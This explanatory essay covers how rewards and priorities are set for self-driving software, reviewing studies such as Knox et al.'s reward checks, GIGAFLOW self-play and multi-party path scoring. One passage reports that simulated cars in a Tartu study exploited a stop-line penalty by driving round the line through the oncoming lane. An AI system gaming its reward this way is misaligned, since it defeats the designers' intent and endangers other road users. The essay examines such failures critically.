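Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for mistakes like this in 19 papers on reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. They propose eight checks:

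| Check | What they found |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of a result? | 13 of 19 papers did this |
| Does it rank two trips as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| How much risk does it accept? | None of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Can the car exploit a loophole? | One mild case |
| Does it leave out something important? | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
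| Does it count something twice? | No count; collisions and repair bills overlap |
| Did the designers adjust it until the car drove well? | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Did they publish the full specification? | 1 of 10 |

Knox and colleagues compared the scores of a car that crashes halfway to its destination and one that never leaves its parking space. The planner above fails this check on a 10-kilometre trip. It scores the crash higher than staying parked, because the car earns 5,000 points for progress and loses only 1,000 for crashing.

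The risk check finds the crash rate at which each reward function scores driving and staying parked as equally good. Even the most cautious of the nine would still score driving above staying parked for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, so it shouldn't be judged by road standards.

A seemingly harmless reward for driving a certain way can hurt people outside the car. For example, one paper penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

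These were research projects, not products, and their designers had a practical reason to keep the crash penalty low. A system that has just started learning crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They also suggest expressing every term in the reward function in money to avoid inventing weights, though someone would still have to decide whose losses to include.

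Later researchers have tried to avoid the balancing. *CaRL* (2025) proposes optimising a single reward component, which leaves fewer weights to get wrong, but designers still have to decide what counts towards that component.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and penalised them for crossing a stop line at a red light. The line covered only the lane entering the junction, and some cars exploited this loophole by driving round the line through the oncoming lane. This explained about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected in a later test. Most of the others happened because the test defined running a red light more strictly than the training had.

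### Copying drivers, or working out what they want

Software can also learn by imitation, predicting what a human driver would do next and doing it. Nobody has to write a reward function, but the software learns bad habits along with good ones. If the recorded drivers creep forward while a pedestrian is still on the crossing, the car will learn to creep too, even if its makers have promised to put pedestrians first. A human who creeps may be watching the pedestrian's face, ready to stop if she stumbles, but the recording shows this attention much less clearly than the car's movement.

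Engineers can choose better drivers to copy but, as with Waymo's Reference Driver, somebody has to decide which drivers are good enough.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers priorities from driving, has a different weakness, because many sets of priorities fit the same behaviour. Consider a driver who always slows to 20 mph outside a school with a speed camera. She may care about the children or she may dislike fines, and the recordings fit both explanations. If the council removes the camera, a car that learned to protect the children will still slow down, but one that learned to avoid fines won't. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the method in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), noted the extreme case in which every outcome is worth zero, so any behaviour is optimal.

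Knox and colleagues add that these methods have traditionally learned only the weights for terms that engineers had already chosen, so the objective will leave out a cyclist's discomfort if nobody thought to include it. There also seems to be no way to check a learned reward function without already knowing the right one, though some of the eight checks would still catch gross errors.

Another approach is to show people pairs of trips and ask which is better. Their answers may depend on whether they imagine themselves riding in the car or cycling near it.

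### GIGAFLOW and its many drivers

In self-play, copies of the same software drive all the cars in a simulator, so the traffic gets better as the software does. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used a simulator called GIGAFLOW to train software this way over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, without any human driving data.

Instead of searching for one correct set of weights, they varied the weights. Sisask and colleagues, who followed the same design in Tartu, describe roughly this procedure:

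1. Draw random weights for each simulated vehicle, so that one hates collisions and another barely minds them.
2. Show the software its own weights along with the road.
3. Reward each vehicle according to its own weights.
4. After training, fix the weights to get the kind of driver you want.

The same software thus learns to drive in many different ways. In the Tartu version, changing the weights mostly had the effects the designers intended. Cars with a very low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, though raising the penalty beyond a quarter of its maximum made no further difference. Cars also kept to whichever side of the lane their weights favoured.

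About half of the collisions involved a vehicle whose collision weight was in the lowest tenth of the range, although only about a fifth of all pairs included such a vehicle. The other vehicle's weight made little difference, so a careful driver had limited ability to avoid a collision with a reckless one.

For GIGAFLOW, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report the best performance to date on three driving benchmarks and an average of 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. On Waymax, a benchmark built from recorded traffic, the software's combined score was 99.16 per cent, while the recorded human drivers scored at most 99.07. But the team designed that combined score itself, and the 17.5 years came from a test in which copies of the software also drove the other cars, which should make incidents easier to avoid because all the drivers had learned the same habits.

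Such habits can differ from human ones, as they did in the Tartu cars. Sisask and colleagues staged 63 meetings in which a car on a side road should have yielded to one on a main road. No cars collided, but the main-road car gave way in 59 per cent of the meetings. When the researchers hid the line that marks who must yield, only one outcome changed, so the way the cars shared junctions had almost nothing to do with the rule.

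Their behaviour towards pedestrians was just as uneven:

| Pedestrian at a crosswalk | What the car did |
|---|---|
| Waiting at the side | Stopped in 39% of cases |
| Walking across | Stopped in 14%, passed behind her in 71%, drove across in front of her in 15% |

The reward had no term for yielding to pedestrians or for delaying other people, and pedestrians in training followed fixed paths whatever the car did. Raising all the reward's weights, as the researchers did for their tests, gives the car a stronger incentive to avoid crashes but no incentive to be more considerate.

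The Tartu software also scored much lower than GIGAFLOW on standard tests, about 30 out of 100 compared with 93. This suggests that the method is hard to repeat, but it doesn't cast much doubt on the original results, because the Tartu software was a tenth of the size and learned on a different kind of map.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call conventions that don't fit human traffic "alien". GIGAFLOW needed nine separately tuned reward terms to produce natural driving, they say, and they replaced most of that tuning with a little imitation. *SPACeR* (2025) had earlier anchored self-play to a large model of human driving. Cornelisse and colleagues kept the reward simple (plus 1 for reaching the goal, minus 1 for crashing or leaving the road) and penalised the software for departing too far from a model of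 human driving. They then put one car under the software's control in recorded traffic:

| Training | Scenes with a crash that was the car's fault |
|---|---|
| Self-play only | 2.1% |
| Imitation of 52 days of driving | 1.6% |
| Self-play plus 30 minutes of human driving | 0.7% |

The simple reward would fail Knox and colleagues' risk check badly, because it favours driving over staying put whenever the car is more likely to arrive than to crash. Yet even without human data, the car crashed in under 3 per cent of scenes. It could usually reach its goal without hitting anyone, so it seldom had to choose between progress and safety. When that choice is rare, a bad weight in the reward can go unnoticed for a long time.

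A car can learn the conventions people follow from half an hour of recordings, but it also learns the recorded drivers' priorities. If those drivers squeeze past cyclists, the penalty for departing from human driving will push the car to do the same.

### Scoring a path for several parties

A different approach is to give each party its own score. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, try this on a car behind a cyclist who is doing 5 km/h on a 30 km/h road, where the lane markings forbid overtaking. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to get on, and the cyclist wants room and doesn't want a car on her tail. Each rates a path from 0 to 1, and the total is:

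$$\text{score} = B \times (w_1 \times \text{policymaker} + w_2 \times \text{driver} + w_3 \times \text{cyclist})$$

B is a balance factor that equals 1 when the weights are equal and falls to zero if any party has no weight. The researchers compared staying behind with overtaking at a small, medium or large gap. With equal weights, overtaking at a small gap ranked first and staying behind ranked last. Small changes in the weights could change which option ranked first.

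The rating formulas help to explain this awkward result for a method meant to take the cyclist into account. Once the driver's patience runs out, his rating halves every 3.5 seconds that the car stays close behind the cyclist. The cyclist's rating also falls the longer the car follows her. But the policymaker's rating is still 82 per cent of the maximum when the car is a metre over the line. Equal weights therefore don't give the parties equal influence, because the formulas lower one party's rating much more readily than another's. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that police might consider crossing the line illegal, whatever the distance.

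The balance factor can't correct this. It depends only on the weights, so it multiplies the scores of all four paths by the same number and doesn't change which one is chosen. At most, designers can use it to see that their weights are lopsided.

The method is more useful for inspection because it works on paths from any planner, so a regulator without access to the company's code could still see which party loses out. The researchers present it as a way to expose such tensions, not as permission to break traffic rules.

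Someone has to find out what a party's reasons are before scoring them. In their 2025 interviews with 18 experts, Suryana and colleagues first asked open questions about what a car should consider, and sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason. Several have no obvious place in an ordinary cost function. One expert wanted cars to avoid looking threatening. Another warned that lanes reserved for self-driving cars could exclude people who can't afford one, and a third thought designers shouldn't rely on the person inside to keep the car safe.

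The researchers draw on these and the answers about overtaking a cyclist to propose that a car should put safety first, and may depart from a rule within limits when following it strictly would defeat more important values. The interviews are a good way to find missing terms, but they don't show how much weight each term should get. Because 12 of the 18 experts were academics, the list's entries about cyclists mostly reflect what academics think cyclists want.

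### Real conflicts and mistaken ones

Changing the weights only helps if the parties' interests conflict. Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, distinguish actual conflicts from those that a party only believes exist. Two cars that approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends have an actual conflict if neither will let the other go first. If one would readily wait but the other's software predicts that it won't, both may stop. This conflict is only believed, because there is a solution that suits both, and a clearer signal would resolve it.

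The opposite mistake is probably more common around cyclists. A car passes close by, legally and without touching anyone, and the cyclist is frightened. The conflict is real, but the car can't detect her discomfort and so its software registers none. Rakow and colleagues suggest three possible remedies:

- **Beliefs.** Improve the sensors and software so that the car can recognise signs of discomfort.
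- **Behaviour.** Disable close overtaking.
- **Goals.** Relax the travel-time target, so that the car can wait for more room.

Any one of these can be enough. Disabling close overtaking looks the most reliable, because it works even when the car misreads the cyclist.

To find such conflicts before release, designers would model a car that gives little weight to cyclists' comfort, search for situations where it upsets cyclists while obeying the law, and show these to cyclists. The cyclists might mention problems the designers had not thought of, such as noise or spray from puddles. The procedure is sensible, but the paper does not include a test on a real car. It also does not specify how often a car may disregard a value before it counts as misaligned, which is close to the question of how much weight the value should have.

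### An owner's knob or one setting for everybody

Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed in *The Ethical Knob* (2017) that the passenger should choose whom the car puts first in an unavoidable crash. Their imaginary knob turns from altruistic, which favours other people, through impartial to egoistic, which favours the passenger. The manufacturer would only have to carry out the choice, and the passenger would bear the moral burden. This has some appeal, since human drivers already make their own choices in emergencies.

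Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued for one mandatory setting in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017). They think a free choice would lead to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had. With invented numbers, suppose each owner's risk of death is 4 in 10 million trips if both choose a considerate setting. Switching to a selfish one lowers an owner's own risk by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Each cell gives owner 1's risk, then owner 2's:

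| | Owner 2 considerate | Owner 2 selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1 considerate** | 4, 4 | 6, 3 |
| **Owner 1 selfish** | 3, 6 | 5, 5 |

Each of the two owners is safer with the selfish setting, whatever the other does. Both therefore choose it and face a risk of 5 instead of 4. Neither can lower that risk by switching back alone, but a law requiring both to switch would make both safer. Gogoll and Müller favour a setting that minimises risk for everyone.

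The argument depends on the selfish setting harming others more than it helps its owner. If it lowered the owner's risk by 2 and raised the other's by 1, two owners who both chose it would each go from 4 to 3, and there would be no dilemma. In Geisslinger and colleagues' simulations, switching the planner away from the selfish setting lowered other people's risk by more than it raised the car's own, which suggests that the condition holds in ordinary traffic.

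The table also leaves out everyone without a knob, such as pedestrians. A pedestrian bears the extra risk from selfish cars but can't choose a selfish setting in return. This is a stronger reason for a common rule than the dilemma between owners, because she would be worse off even if all the owners were happy with selfish settings.

A mandatory setting has drawbacks too. People told Bonnefon and colleagues that a law requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers would put them off buying a self-driving car, and if the government gets a single setting wrong, every car will have the same fault. These are reasons to choose the setting carefully and to revise it, but they don't entitle an owner to decide how much danger other people should face.

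A car can still follow its occupants' preferences where other people's safety isn't at stake. In an example from Rakow and colleagues, a car on a motorway may trade travel time against emissions and smooth traffic, but it asks the driver before exceeding the 20 per cent delay he has said he will tolerate. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) similarly describes a car that saves less fuel when its passenger has an important meeting. Tesla's faster profiles are harder to defend on this basis, because they change how the car drives around people who didn't choose them.

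When driving software is trained with varied reward weights, as GIGAFLOW's was, the company can easily add a control that changes how the car drives without retraining the software. A regulator would then have to test every setting available to the company or its customers.

### Testing the car on people who respond

Any setting can also stop working as intended once people get used to it. Recorded traffic can't show this, because the people in it were responding to whoever was driving at the time. Cornelisse and colleagues tested their cars among recorded drivers, copies of the same software, and simulated drivers who keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The simulated drivers react, but they don't learn what the car tends to do.

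The people in the recordings don't brake or swerve to avoid the car, so the test can be too harsh. Each scene lasts nine seconds, so a fault in 0.7 per cent of them means a crash about every 21 minutes of such traffic, and real drivers would surely prevent some of those crashes. But the test can also be too lenient, because recorded pedestrians can't learn that this car always stops and act on it.

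Suppose 100 pedestrians each meet a car with one passenger. As in the earlier crossing example, the passenger loses 6 seconds if the pedestrian goes first, and she loses 8 if she waits. At first only 10 of them go first, but after a few months 60 do:

| | At first | After people adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to passengers | 60 s | 360 s |
| Delay to pedestrians | 720 s | 320 s |
| Total delay | 780 s | 680 s |

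An engineer who counts only the passengers' time would conclude that the setting had failed, while one who counts everyone's time would see a small improvement. Neither would see this effect if they tested only on the old recordings. If the car fails to stop for one in a million people who step out, and six times as many people now step out, then six times as many get hit, even though the software hasn't changed.

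In self-play, the other drivers do respond to the car, but they are copies of the same program and may respond differently from drivers that aren't. When Sisask and colleagues tested their cars in another simulator, some pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming toward them. The two cars facing each other braked in time, but then neither made room. The researchers say their cars probably scored poorly partly because they relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

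A better test would give simulated pedestrians and drivers their own goals and let them keep learning until none of them could gain by changing their behavior. Engineers could then compare settings by how the simulated people behave after adapting, as well as on the first day. They would still have to confirm the result with real people, and a short trial may miss the change. In Oslo, the share of cyclists who said they never yielded to the shuttles took about three months to rise.

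Pedestrians' adaptation also affects cars that learn from people. If pedestrians learn to hang back from assertive cars, later recordings will show them hanging back. Software that learns priorities from those recordings may infer that pedestrians don't mind waiting and give their time even less weight.
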